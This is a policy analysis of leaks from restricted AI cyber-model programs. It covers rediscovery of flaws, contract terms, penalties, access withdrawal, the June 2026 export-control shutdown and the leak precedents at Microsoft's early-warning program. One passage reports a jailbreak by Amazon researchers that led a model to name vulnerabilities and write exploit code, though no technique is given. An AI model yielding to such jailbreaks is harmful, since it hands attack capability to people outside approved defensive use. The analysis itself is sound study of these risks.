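Kim and the Linux distributors had agreed to keep the details of Kim's flaw secret until May 12, but a developer called SiCk published an exploit before then. SiCk (2026) wrote in *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* that the exploit came from reading the public fix, with no contact with anyone in the agreement, though Help Net Security called the publication a third-party leak. iTnews reported in *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure* that SiCk had not used AI to find the flaw.

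The explanation is believable because the fix was public and another researcher had already said that it resembled a recent, well-known flaw. But a real leaker could have told the same story, and no one could have determined from the exploit alone whether it was true.

AI makes it more common for people to find the same flaw independently. *Security bugs*, the Linux kernel documentation's rules for reporting flaws, now tells people to treat any bug they found with AI as public, because several researchers tend to find the same one, "often on the same day." According to iTnews, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of Linux, has said that different groups report the same flaw within the few days it takes to merge a fix.

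Part of the reason is that AI agents tend to notice the same things. In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had agents look for bugs of all kinds in 20 software projects. Among bugs of the same type, those found by separate runs of one model overlapped with each other a median of 6.3 times more than with the bugs that human maintainers had fixed. Two strangers who use similar agents to search the same library may well find the same flaw.

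A hypothetical example shows how this helps a leaker. Suppose there is a 2% chance that someone at an approved organization leaks the library's flaw before the patch, and an equal chance that an unconnected attacker finds it in the same period. If an exploit then appears, a leak and an independent discovery are about equally likely explanations. If better public models raise the attacker's chance to 20%, a leak would explain only about one in eleven such cases.

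Some flaws are much harder to rediscover. Eleven of the 95 in the AISLE benchmark were missed by all ten cheap models, even with a security briefing on the code and four passes each. A leaker who knew of one of those would have more trouble claiming coincidence. Investigators could run public models on the library several times to see how often they find the flaw, ideally before anyone publishes it, since later models might have been trained on the answer.

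Any such result would soon be out of date. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) compared GPT-6 sol with GPT-5.6 sol under the same conditions. The newer model found 58 vulnerabilities that the older one missed, and missed only four that the older one found.

Coincidence is a much less plausible explanation for a leaked artifact than for leaked knowledge. Two people can independently find the same mistake in read_header, but they are very unlikely to write 60 lines of code with the same odd variable names and comments.

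### What is hard to pass on in conversation

A leaker can name the vulnerable function in conversation but can't recite the exploit. Mythos Preview's FreeBSD exploit needed more than 1,000 bytes of precisely arranged data and had room for only 200 at a time, so the model split it across six requests to the server. Someone who heard that summary would still have to work out what those bytes are.

The listener's own model may not be able to turn a description of a flaw into a working exploit. Cloudflare, a Glasswing partner, ran other leading models through the same testing setup it used for Mythos Preview. Those models found a fair number of the same bugs but stopped before combining them into a working attack. The gap between 88 and 20 tasks in CyberBinGym also suggests this limit. For a difficult flaw, the exploit may therefore be much more useful to the listener than a description, and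 to share it the leaker has to send a file that investigators might trace.

This protection weakens as the listener's model improves. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. Someone with access to a model that good would need little more than the function's name, and might not need the name at all.

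Bulk leaks also require copying files, because an analyst might remember the names of five faulty functions but not the contents of 500 reports. Copying makes it much more likely that logs and watermarks will identify the source.

### Methods that leave with an employee

People who work with a restricted model also learn how to get good results from it, and they take that skill to their next job. Some of what they learn can be explained in a sentence. For example, when Paina and colleagues asked agents to check a whole project for bugs, the agents found less than 1% of those that maintainers later fixed. Having the agents check small groups of files separately raised that share about tenfold.

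Much of this knowledge is already public. In April, Carlini and colleagues described Anthropic's method, in which the model ranks files by how likely they are to contain flaws, a separate agent examines each file, and another agent judges whether each reported flaw is real and interesting. AISLE has published its scanner's code. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), the developer who added the faulty OpenBSD code in 1998 describes running his own workflow on it. He already knew where the flaw was, so his test is stronger evidence about analyzing code than about choosing which code to analyze.

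Other skills are harder to transfer. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that Palo Alto Networks, a security company with access to Mythos, found that about 30% of the flaws reported in its products were false alarms. The rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. An employee who moved to a rival would know that this training helps, but would have to repeat it on the rival's systems.

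An employee may also learn to recognize a type of mistake. VulnCheck's *Copy Fail's Descendants* lists several Linux flaws, including Dirty Frag, that followed Copy Fail, a flaw that became public in late April. SiCk recognized the fix for Dirty Frag partly because of the resemblance to Copy Fail. A patch for the compression library would fix the flaw in read_header, but the bank's former analyst could still look for the same mistake in other libraries.

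A developer can't watermark a habit of checking small groups of files, and an honest employee has good reason to use it again. A contract might restrict some specific techniques, but they would be hard to separate from the general skill that makes someone employable. The former analyst does lose access to the restricted model, which limits what the methods can achieve until a comparable model goes on public sale.

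## Confidentiality agreements and contractual penalties

A developer can require customers to sign confidentiality agreements that cover spoken disclosures, which can't be watermarked. If it learns that a customer broke the agreement, it can sue. How much protection this gives depends on what the customer agreed to and what a court would award for a breach.

### What approved users promise

In August, the application form for OpenAI's cyber program included an addendum to the customer's main contract. Under the addendum, customers may use the program only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes" and only through their own staff. They may not give outsiders an approved login or API key, or sell them access to the program's capabilities. They must tell OpenAI immediately if they suspect that someone has used a login without permission or for an unapproved purpose. A bank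 that disciplined an analyst for lending his login but didn't tell OpenAI would therefore be breaking the contract itself.

Permission may also cover only some kinds of security work. A contractor approved for OpenAI's government version may use it only for the approved government work, not to protect its own business. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, a help page from June, tells organizations to reserve a workspace for internal security and keep customer traffic out of it. Firms in OpenAI's partner program may provide managed services, in which their trained staff operate the model and clients receive the results.

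Anthropic explains its rules on help pages but shows the legal terms of its cyber program only to applicants. Under Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, customers must accept any additional program terms before they get access. Anthropic may also limit customers to the uses they described in their applications, as it did for one applicant in a September approval email.

A firm that wants to use Claude on clients' systems must also accept the Anthropic Cyber Defender Partner Addendum. In October, Anthropic required such firms to confirm six security commitments too. Anthropic does not appear to have published the addendum, so outsiders can't tell whether it sets a fixed payment for leaks or limits what a firm may tell its clients.

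| | OpenAI's published terms | Anthropic's published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted purpose | Defensive, authorized security work | Work that the access tier and Usage Policy allow |
| Serving clients | Separate partner program | Separate approval for each service or product |
| Owner of the model's output | The customer | The customer |
| Limit on what a customer may owe | None for breaches of the cyber addendum | By default, 12 months' fees, except for third-party claims |
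| Fixed payment for a leak | None | None |

### Whose secret it is

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, its standard business contract, treats prompts and outputs as the customer's confidential information. If a bank uses the model to develop an exploit, this clause requires Anthropic to keep the exploit secret but doesn't require the bank to. An analyst who leaks it therefore betrays the bank's confidence rather than Anthropic's.

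The developer may still have other grounds for complaint. Lending a login breaks OpenAI's rule against sharing credentials, and selling an exploit to criminals breaks both companies' rules on permitted use. These rules are harder to apply to an analyst who mentions over dinner that a program mishandles long file names, because he hasn't shared access to the model and his listener may be another defender.

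The published terms thus cover access leaks much better than knowledge leaks. To cover knowledge leaks like the dinner conversation, a developer would have to make customers promise not to disclose their findings. Anthropic's first agreements with its Glasswing partners included such restrictions, which lasted less than two months.

### How Anthropic lifted Glasswing's limits on sharing

When Project Glasswing started in April, Anthropic said it would share the partners' findings itself, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*. The partners had to keep their findings inside the program. Anthropic later said that there had never been a specific Glasswing nondisclosure agreement, but that partners had asked for confidentiality and their agreements included it. Babu (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic to let partners share Mythos cybersecurity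 findings with others*, that the partners wanted assurances before sharing sensitive findings and worried that attackers would target them.

These concerns were reasonable, but the restrictions also covered findings that other companies needed. JPMorganChase was the only bank among the named launch partners, according to American Banker's *Anthropic frees Mythos partners to share cyber findings*. If it found a flaw in software that small banks also used, it could not formally warn them. Quartz reported that banks with access were passing findings to community and regional banks, so some warnings seem to have reached them anyway.

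In the week of May 11, Anthropic began telling Project Glasswing partners that they could generally disclose their membership and share findings, best practices, tools and code at their own discretion. They could share with security teams at other companies, industry bodies, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. Anthropic still expected them to follow responsible-disclosure norms, such as allowing reasonable time for a fix and limiting details that attackers could use, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*.

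On May 18, Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat who co-chairs a House Democratic commission on AI, released a letter asking Anthropic to drop the restriction. "No entity should be contractually restricted from warning others," he wrote (Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*, 2026). He argued that a large hospital or utility with access to Mythos should be able to warn smaller ones that run similar software. He accepted the need for some vetting and asked OpenAI to adopt the same approach.

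Gottheimer's office presented the change as a response to his letter, but American Banker pointed out that Anthropic had started telling partners about it days before he released the letter. Quartz described wider pressure from lawmakers and others who thought the restrictions hurt smaller organizations. Competition may also have contributed. OpenAI had launched Daybreak a week earlier, and Gizmodo's *Anthropic Is Loosening the Secrecy Around Claude Mythos* described Daybreak as much less secretive from the start.

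A good reason to keep a software flaw secret until a patch exists is that each organization that learns of it might leak it. If each had an independent 1% chance of doing so before the patch, telling five organizations would create about a 5% chance of a leak, and telling 200 about an 87% chance. A small hospital often can't fix the software on its own, so warning it early may add to the risk without helping it much.

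This argument is weaker if the hospital can protect itself in the meantime, for example by turning off file uploads. A partner could then send that instruction without naming the faulty function. Attackers who saw the notice would learn which program to search, but finding the flaw would take them longer. Secrecy is much less useful once the patch is out.

Gottheimer was right that a blanket ban would block useful warnings, and the revised policy allows the dangerous details to be delayed. But it also makes a leak harder to prove. Under the old rule, a partner who passed a finding to a journalist was probably in breach. Now the partner may have been entitled to share it, and Anthropic would have to show that the partner disclosed too much or too soon.

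The change doesn't require anyone to warn a small hospital either, because partners share at their own discretion. Anthropic does not appear to have published the revised agreements. The agreements may still apply to some work, since Anthropic said in October that Glasswing members would keep their existing terms for the models they were already using.

### Disclosures that a contract can't forbid

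Some disclosures have legal protection whatever the contract says. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, people aren't liable for revealing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if they do it solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employer that leaves notice of this immunity out of its confidentiality agreements can't recover extra damages or legal fees under the Act from an employee who never received the notice. The Securities and Exchange Commission also forbids using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. In Britain, a contract term is void if it would prevent a worker from making a disclosure that whistleblowing law protects.

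Suppose a model finds a serious flaw in a bank's systems, and an analyst discovers that her managers have been hiding it from investors. She could report the concealment to the commission. She would have much less protection if she warned a hospital about an unfixed flaw in someone else's software, because the flaw probably isn't a violation of law and the hospital probably isn't a body to which she can make a protected report. The wording of the contract therefore matters a great deal for warnings of this kind.

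### Proving a breach and a loss

To recover substantial damages, a developer normally has to prove that the customer broke a promise and that this caused a loss. Civil courts usually require the developer to show that its claim is more likely true than not. A long exact match between a leaked exploit and the developer's log could be strong evidence. If only the flaw matches, the evidence might be too weak, because an outsider could have found the same flaw independently.

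A contract can help the developer get evidence. Under Anthropic's standard terms, the company can make reasonable requests for information about how a customer uses its services, and the customer must cooperate. A bank that holds its own logs therefore can't ignore such a request after a leak, though it could still argue that a request for its clients' secrets is unreasonable.

Proving the loss may be harder. If criminals use the bank's exploit against a hospital, the hospital suffers most of the harm. The developer's own losses might include the cost of an investigation and damage to its reputation, which is hard to price. Both companies' terms require the customer to cover certain third-party claims arising from misuse, but this helps the developer only if a victim makes a claim against it.

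Standard limits on liability can reduce the amount further. By default, a customer owes Anthropic no more than the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, apart from third-party claims, and doesn't have to pay for lost profits or other indirect losses. If the eight-person testing firm had paid $40,000 in that period, Anthropic could recover at most $40,000 for its own losses. OpenAI's addendum removes the customer's liability limits, and Anthropic's unpublished program terms might do the same.

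### When a court will enforce a fixed payment

A developer could avoid having to prove its loss by writing a fixed sum into the contract, such as $1 million for leaking an exploit. Lawyers call this liquidated damages. Courts will enforce a fixed sum only if it isn't a penalty, and legal systems differ on what counts as a penalty.

The leading English decision is *Cavendish v Makdessi* (2015). Talal Makdessi had sold a controlling stake in an advertising group and promised not to compete with it. When he broke the promise, the contract allowed the buyer to withhold about $44 million of the remaining price. The UK Supreme Court upheld the arrangement, saying that a clause is a penalty if it imposes a burden "out of all proportion to any legitimate interest" the other side has in seeing the promise kept.

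In a case decided alongside it, the court upheld an £85 charge for a driver who overstayed a free parking limit by almost an hour. The parking company had suffered no direct loss, but it had a legitimate interest in keeping spaces available for other drivers. A developer could argue that it has a legitimate interest in keeping a restricted model away from criminals, even when a particular leak causes it little financial loss.

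In the US, many courts follow section 356 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under this section, a fixed sum for a breach must be reasonable in light of the expected or actual loss and the difficulty of proving that loss. The difficulty of proof would help a developer, since reputational harm is hard to measure. But a flat $1 million for every breach, from leaking an exploit to reporting a change of address late, would look like a punishment. Separate amounts for different breaches would be easier to defend, with perhaps $5,000 for lending a login and far more for selling a working exploit.

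Anthropic's standard contract uses California law for most customers and Irish law for those in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Even a London bank therefore could not normally rely directly on the Makdessi decision. In California, a business that challenges a fixed sum generally has to show that the sum was unreasonable when the parties signed. Ireland's Court of Appeal held in 2018 that it was still bound by an older test, under which the sum must be a genuine estimate of the loss. A developer that chose a high figure to deter leaks would have more trouble defending it in Ireland.

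### Court orders and trade secrets

Damages come too late to stop an exploit from spreading, so a developer may want an injunction, a court order that forbids someone to pass it on. Under OpenAI's standard contract from 2025, both sides accept that money alone would not make up for a leak of confidential information. A judge doesn't have to agree, but the clause may help the developer get an injunction. Anthropic's contract requires 45 days of informal discussion before arbitration, though either side can ask a court for an order without waiting. Courts can act quickly, as one did after Alberta's voter list leaked.

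An injunction can still fail if the information is already out. In August 2008, Boston's transit agency persuaded a judge to temporarily bar three MIT students from presenting flaws in its fare cards at DEF CON, a hacker conference. The conference had already handed out their slides, and the agency itself made a more detailed report public in a court filing. Another judge lifted the order ten days later. An AI developer would have a stronger legal case against a customer that had promised confidentiality, but it would have to avoid revealing the flaw in its own filings.

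The owner of a trade secret can sue people who never signed a contract. Under the US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, this includes a buyer who knew, or had reason to know, that the seller was breaking a duty to keep the secret. A court can award the owner's losses and the buyer's gains, plus up to twice that amount if the conduct was willful and malicious.

However, the exploit normally belongs to the bank, so the bank would have the better claim. The developer would need a secret of its own, such as details of an unreleased model. The Act also doesn't prohibit independent discovery. A flaw that anyone could find in public code with a public model would be a weak trade secret.

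### Reaching the person who leaked

The developer's contract is usually with the bank, not the analyst. OpenAI's addendum makes the bank responsible for everything that happens under its approved credentials, so OpenAI could bring a claim against the bank, which could then fire or sue the analyst. This gives the bank a good reason to supervise its staff. But it could also discourage the bank from reporting a leak, despite its duty to report, because doing so could expose it to unlimited liability.

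Google's *Advanced AI Safety Addendum*, which covers certain advanced models on Google's cloud, requires resellers' contracts with their customers to impose equivalent duties and give Google the right to enforce them directly. AI developers could similarly ask employers to have each approved analyst sign a promise that the developer could enforce. The developer could then sue the analyst personally, but couldn't collect $1 million from someone with $50,000 in savings.

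Both developers' standard contracts require arbitration for most disputes, which makes it easier to enforce penalties against foreign customers because more than 170 countries have joined the New York Convention and generally agree to enforce foreign arbitration awards. The developer would still have to find the customer's assets to collect. If a government ordered a company to hand over its access, the company might consider a lawsuit in San Francisco a smaller risk than refusing.

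Developers can avoid some of these cases by screening applicants carefully. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that someone could divert the model's capabilities or compel access. Such screening may exclude honest companies because of where they are based, but it is more practical than trying to enforce a contract against a hostile government.

### How much a penalty deters

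A simple model multiplies the size of the penalty by the chance that the leaker will have to pay it:

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of attribution × chance of enforcement × penalty

Suppose there is a 30% chance that the developer detects a leak. If it does, there is a 50% chance that it can show who was responsible, and if it can, a 50% chance that it can collect the penalty. For a $1 million penalty, the expected penalty would be 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 × $1 million = $75,000, and the leaker would have a 92.5% chance of paying nothing.

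| Situation | Expected penalty |
|---|---|
| Original example | $75,000 |
| Penalty doubled to $2 million | $150,000 |
| Chance of detection doubled to 60% | $150,000 |
| Shared logins cut the chance of attribution from 50% to 5% | $7,500 |
| Contract limits the payment to $40,000 in fees | $3,000 |

A leaker who cared only about money would compare these amounts with what he could earn. In 2024 the exploit broker Crowdfense advertised payments of up to $7 million for tools that break into iPhones. With the probabilities in the example, a penalty would have to exceed $93 million to outweigh a sale at that price, though most exploits are worth far less. A court might well refuse to enforce a penalty that large, and few analysts could pay it.

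If each leak independently carries a 7.5% chance of punishment, someone who leaks ten times has about a 54% chance of being punished at least once. The threat of a lawsuit should therefore deter a regular seller more than it deters someone planning a single sale.

In the model, doubling the penalty has the same effect as doubling the chance of detection, but research on crime suggests that people don't respond to the two equally. In a 2013 review, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the evidence for deterrence is much more consistent for the certainty of being caught than for the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters much crime. His review dealt mainly with policing and prison, so it's an imperfect guide to security professionals, who have careers to lose. Still, it suggests that a developer would do better to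 give every analyst a separate login than to increase the penalty tenfold.

Studies suggest that sanctions play a modest role in workplace security. A 2019 meta-analysis by Simon Trang and Benedikt Brendel found that sanctions had an overall effect on rule-breaking, and that the effect was stronger for malicious behavior than for other violations. This is encouraging for a developer worried about deliberate leaks. Another 2019 meta-analysis, by Alec Cram, John D'Arcy and Jeffrey Proudfoot, found that compliance was more closely related to employees' attitudes and personal ethics than to punishment. Much of this research relies on what employees say they would do, often about everyday security rules, so it can't show how many would refuse a large offer for an exploit.

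The model also leaves out people who don't think of leaking as a transaction. A loyal analyst may never consider selling her employer's secrets, even if she is sure nobody would find out. Someone who believes the public is in danger may publish a flaw and accept the consequences. A careless employee who forwards a report to the wrong address isn't weighing any penalty, so training would probably help more than a larger fine.

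Reputation and access can matter more than damages, partly because nobody has to win a lawsuit to take them away. If being identified would end a career worth $1 million to the analyst, his expected loss is 0.3 × 0.5 × $1 million = $150,000, twice the expected loss from the $1 million contractual penalty. A testing firm that depends on a restricted model could lose clients as soon as the developer closed its account, long before an arbitrator heard the case.

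## Withdrawing access

A developer can stop serving a customer without a judge's permission. Anthropic's program rules allow it to narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion," if it sees activity that violates its policies. A firm can also lose its place if it uses the program to serve clients without approval. In its September approval email, Anthropic reserved the right to withdraw access from a customer whose work fell outside the uses it had described.

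### How much to cut off

If the developer traces a leaked exploit to the approved bank, it could disable one API key, one analyst's account, one workspace or the whole bank's access. The narrower options depend on how the bank set up its account before the leak. If the analyst has her own login, the developer can close it without affecting her colleagues, but disabling a key shared by twelve analysts stops all twelve. On Anthropic's Team plan, the cyber permissions apply to every user, so Anthropic would have to either close one person's account entirely or withdraw the permissions from everyone.

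To cut off a whole company, the developer has to remove every account it uses. Anthropic, for example, treats a company's Claude account and its Claude Console account as separate organizations, and a customer can link up to ten Google Cloud projects or Amazon accounts. If the developer misses one, the company's staff can keep using the model through it.

| What the developer cuts off | What it needs | Who else loses access | How a leaker might continue |
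|---|---|---|---|
| A key | The right key, and a way to end sessions already open | Anyone who shares the key | Use another key |
| A person | A separate account for each user | Nobody | Borrow a colleague's login |
| A workspace | A customer that keeps its teams apart | The rest of the team | Move to another workspace |
| An organization | A full list of its accounts | All its other users | Join another approved firm |
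| A country | Reliable evidence of location or nationality | Everyone from that country | Fake a location, or ask someone elsewhere |
| A model | Nothing about the users | Everyone | Use a rival's model |

Anthropic's software automatically withdraws the program's permissions from every workspace of an organization that exceeds its seat limit, so nobody at Anthropic has to judge whether the organization meant harm.

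### Time to notice and time to act

The damage from an access leak depends on how long the developer takes to notice it and then close the account. Suppose an analyst's friend borrows his login and gets two exploits a day from the model. If the developer notices after 14 days and takes another day to close the account, the friend will have 30 exploits. Closing the account immediately after noticing would reduce that to 28, while noticing a week earlier would reduce it to 16. Slow detection was the larger problem in the Mythos Preview incident, in which the unapproved group had at least two weeks of access.

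Withdrawing access quickly matters more when detection is fast. A developer that detects a leak after one day and cuts off access the next day loses four exploits, twice as many as one that does so immediately on detection.

Closing the account does not recover any exploits the friend has already copied. The developer can still make them less useful by using the log to identify the flaws they target and warning the software's maintainers. If the bank holds the log, the developer needs the bank's help to do this.

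### The June 2026 shutdown

The largest withdrawal of access so far followed the discovery of a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, rather than a leak by a customer. On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and its less restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5, to a small number of Glasswing partners. Researchers at Amazon then found the jailbreak. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got Fable to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

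On June 12, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter from the US Commerce Department. Such letters privately notify one company that it needs an export license, and they take effect at once. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes the letter as an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia would get the models.

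Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it turned off both models for all customers within hours. It also had a strong reason to be cautious because the letter threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*.

The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, as saying that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It later tested eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, and reported that all could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest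 in that result, but if it is right, the shutdown kept little from attackers, who could have used another model.

It was also unclear whether the government had the authority to issue the order. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites official opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. It also notes that the military-intelligence rule Lutnick relied on covers specific countries, whereas his order covered foreigners from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that users of a hosted model never receive its weights or source code, so treating a reply as a release of the technology is "a considerable stretch." Rozenshtein, however, found the legal framework at least plausible on its face.

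On June 26, Lutnick allowed a list of organizations to use Mythos 5 again. He lifted the controls on both models on June 30, after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards and report malicious activity to the government, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had also trained a new filter that it said blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped more harmless requests. Fable returned on July 1, 19 days after a shutdown that took hours.

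### Cutting off people by nationality

A developer can easily revoke access by a trait it has already recorded, such as an account number. Anthropic had no record of its users' nationality. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* points out that Anthropic's sign-up form did not ask for it and that users can fake their location with a VPN, a service that routes their traffic through another country. Even accurate locations would not have identified everyone the order covered, such as a French engineer working in San Francisco.

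Many requests also reach a model indirectly. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warned companies to check internal tools, AI agents and contractors' systems that might send requests to the models automatically. Anthropic might know which company owned such a tool but not who had typed the question.

Even a fairly accurate check for foreign users would have left Anthropic at risk of breaching the order. If Fable had ten million foreign users and the check correctly identified 99% of them, 100,000 would still have kept their access. Mythos 5 had far fewer users, so Anthropic could perhaps have asked each partner to identify its own foreign staff. But that would have taken time, and the order took effect immediately.

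The identity checks in the current cyber program would solve only part of this problem. Anthropic accepts a driver's license, which may not show nationality. A foreign passport doesn't show whether its holder is a permanent US resident, and the order did not cover permanent residents. Administrators can also add colleagues without sending Anthropic each person's ID.

The June 26 letter replaced the nationality test with one that Anthropic could apply. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the letter exempted the listed organizations and their foreign employees, and that Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." All the organizations were American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). A French utility therefore still could not use Mythos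 5, even though a French engineer at a listed American utility could.

Neither test would have done much to prevent artifact leaks. R Street argued that nothing in the original order stopped an American from using the model and forwarding its answers to a foreigner.

### Why parts of the NSA lost access

Parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals-intelligence agency, also lost access to Mythos 5 in June, according to two unnamed people quoted in Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a separate matter, though it might seem to explain the loss. In that dispute, the administration designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products in February and March, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S.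 District Court for the Northern District of California.

But Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the NSA was using Mythos Preview in April despite that designation. Defense One instead attributes the June loss of access to the export controls. The controls were meant to keep Mythos 5 from foreign intelligence services and did not bar American citizens, so the agency's analysts appear to have lost the model because Anthropic had turned it off for everyone. A US official linked the red teams' loss of access to Project Glasswing, through which they had been authorized to use Mythos. The NSA may have kept earlier versions under other arrangements.

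Allied governments also lost access. Anthropic had offered Mythos to the European Union in early June after weeks of negotiation, and the order ended that access within days, according to Chatham House. TechSpot reported that the UK AI Security Institute could no longer use models it was evaluating. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued the US government on June 23, claiming "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

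Researchers at the University of Surrey have since proposed that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. A guarantee might protect an ally from a sudden shutdown, but it could also delay cutting off an allied agency that was leaking.

### Losing access as a punishment

Withdrawing access can punish a customer much faster than a lawsuit can. In 2012, for example, Microsoft removed a partner from a program that shares vulnerability details early.

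How much a customer loses when its access is withdrawn depends on which other models it can use. Suppose a restricted model earns a testing firm $20,000 a month more than the best alternative would. If a comparable model goes on public sale in six months, losing access costs the firm about $120,000. If a rival accepts the firm into its own program after one month, the cost falls to $20,000, plus the trouble of switching. For example, a customer that Anthropic removed might apply to OpenAI, which may not know why the customer left Anthropic's program.

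Large customers can switch too. According to MeriTalk, the Pentagon's chief technology officer said in June that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic. A bank might need months to rebuild its tools around another model, so the threat of losing access would still deter it somewhat, but less than in April, when Anthropic had few close competitors in this kind of work.

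Removing a whole organization also punishes people who did nothing wrong. If one of a bank's 25 approved testers sells an exploit, the other 24 lose access to the model, and the bank's customers are less protected while its remaining flaws go unfixed. The threat of removal is therefore least believable to the most important defenders. The operator of a power grid, for example, probably knows that a developer would hesitate to remove it.

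The threat of losing access, like unlimited liability, could lead a bank to hide a leak. A developer could reduce that risk by promising to let an organization keep its access if it reports a leak promptly, hands over its records and cuts off the person responsible. The promise would need to exclude leaks in which managers took part, because otherwise a dishonest firm could blame one employee and keep its access.

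### Notice, appeals and smaller penalties

If a key is stolen, the developer should cut access first and explain afterward, because a warning gives a leaker time to copy more files. If the breach is administrative, such as an expired certificate or a missing attestation, the developer loses little by giving the customer a few days to fix it.

Anthropic complained in June that the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern, and it called for a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts." In July, the head of the government's export-control bureau told Congress that the letter had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reported. Representative Gregory Meeks objected that private letters to individual companies were replacing rules that apply equally to everyone.

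Customers could make a similar complaint about Anthropic's own program. On its help page, Anthropic does not promise notice or reasons before it withdraws access, or describe an appeal process. Approved users can contest a mistaken block on a particular request, and rejected applicants can reapply after seven days, but neither route is designed for someone who has lost access over a false accusation. A company has more freedom to choose its customers than a government has to restrict a company, but a mistaken cut-off can do a small testing firm the same damage in either case.

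Anthropic can impose smaller penalties by narrowing access. It could move a team from Red Team Access to Defense Access while it investigates, which would block exploit development but still allow incident response. It could also pause one account and ask the employer what happened.

These steps suit weak evidence much better than removal does. In the earlier example of 10,000 users, a detector flagged about 100 honest people along with four or five leakers. If all of them were suspended for three working days, the honest users would together lose about 300 days of work. Asking them to log in again with a hardware key would take each person a few minutes and would stop many thieves, though not an analyst leaking from her own account.

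Appeals are harder when the evidence comes from a secret method. If a developer shows a suspect which wording in a briefing identified her copy, she learns how the canary trap works and can warn others. But if it shows her nothing, she can't point out that 40 colleagues had seen the same copy. An outside reviewer who promised to keep the method secret could examine the evidence and ask her who else had seen her copy, without revealing the wording.

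## Leaks by vetted people in other fields

Restricted-access programs for AI models began only in 2026, so there are few known leaks to learn from. Microsoft, intelligence agencies and makers of hacking tools have given vetted people access to similar secrets for much longer. Some of those people leaked despite the vetting, the logs and the threat of legal penalties.

### Microsoft's early warnings to security companies

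The closest precedent is the Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP), which gives vetted security companies details of flaws in Microsoft's products before Microsoft publishes a fix. The companies use the details to update products such as antivirus software, so their customers have some protection before installing the fix. Attackers could use the same details, so the companies agree by contract to keep them secret.

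On March 13, 2012, Microsoft fixed a critical flaw in the Remote Desktop Protocol, which lets people control a Windows computer from another machine. Two days later it learned that someone had published code that used the flaw to crash computers. Microsoft acknowledged in *Proof-of-Concept Code available for MS12-020* (2012) that the code appeared to match information it had given its partners.

The researcher who found the flaw had passed his work to the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys reports of flaws and passes them to software makers. The initiative denied leaking his work. SecurityWeek reported that the code also contained markers used by Microsoft's security response center, which suggested that the leaked copy had passed through Microsoft. But if every partner received the same markers, the markers could not be used to identify which partner had leaked the code.

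On May 3, seven weeks after the code appeared, Microsoft's *MAPP Update* (2012) announced that Hangzhou DPTech Technologies, a Chinese security company, had broken its nondisclosure agreement. Microsoft removed DPTech from the program and tightened its controls. Network Computing's *Microsoft Drops Chinese Vendor After Windows Exploit Leak* reported that Microsoft would not explain how it had identified DPTech or exactly what the company had done, so outsiders can't check Microsoft's evidence.

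The 2012 leak did limited harm because a fix was already available and the published code could only crash a machine, not take it over. A suspected leak in 2025 was more serious. That May, a researcher won $100,000 at a hacking contest in Berlin for demonstrating a flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. Microsoft released a fix on July 8, but attackers had started using the flaw on July 7.

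MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws* reported that the attacks began only hours after some partners received details. But Reuters reported in July 2025 that partners had also received notices on June 24 and July 3, so a leaker may have had almost two weeks to pass on the information and prepare an attack.

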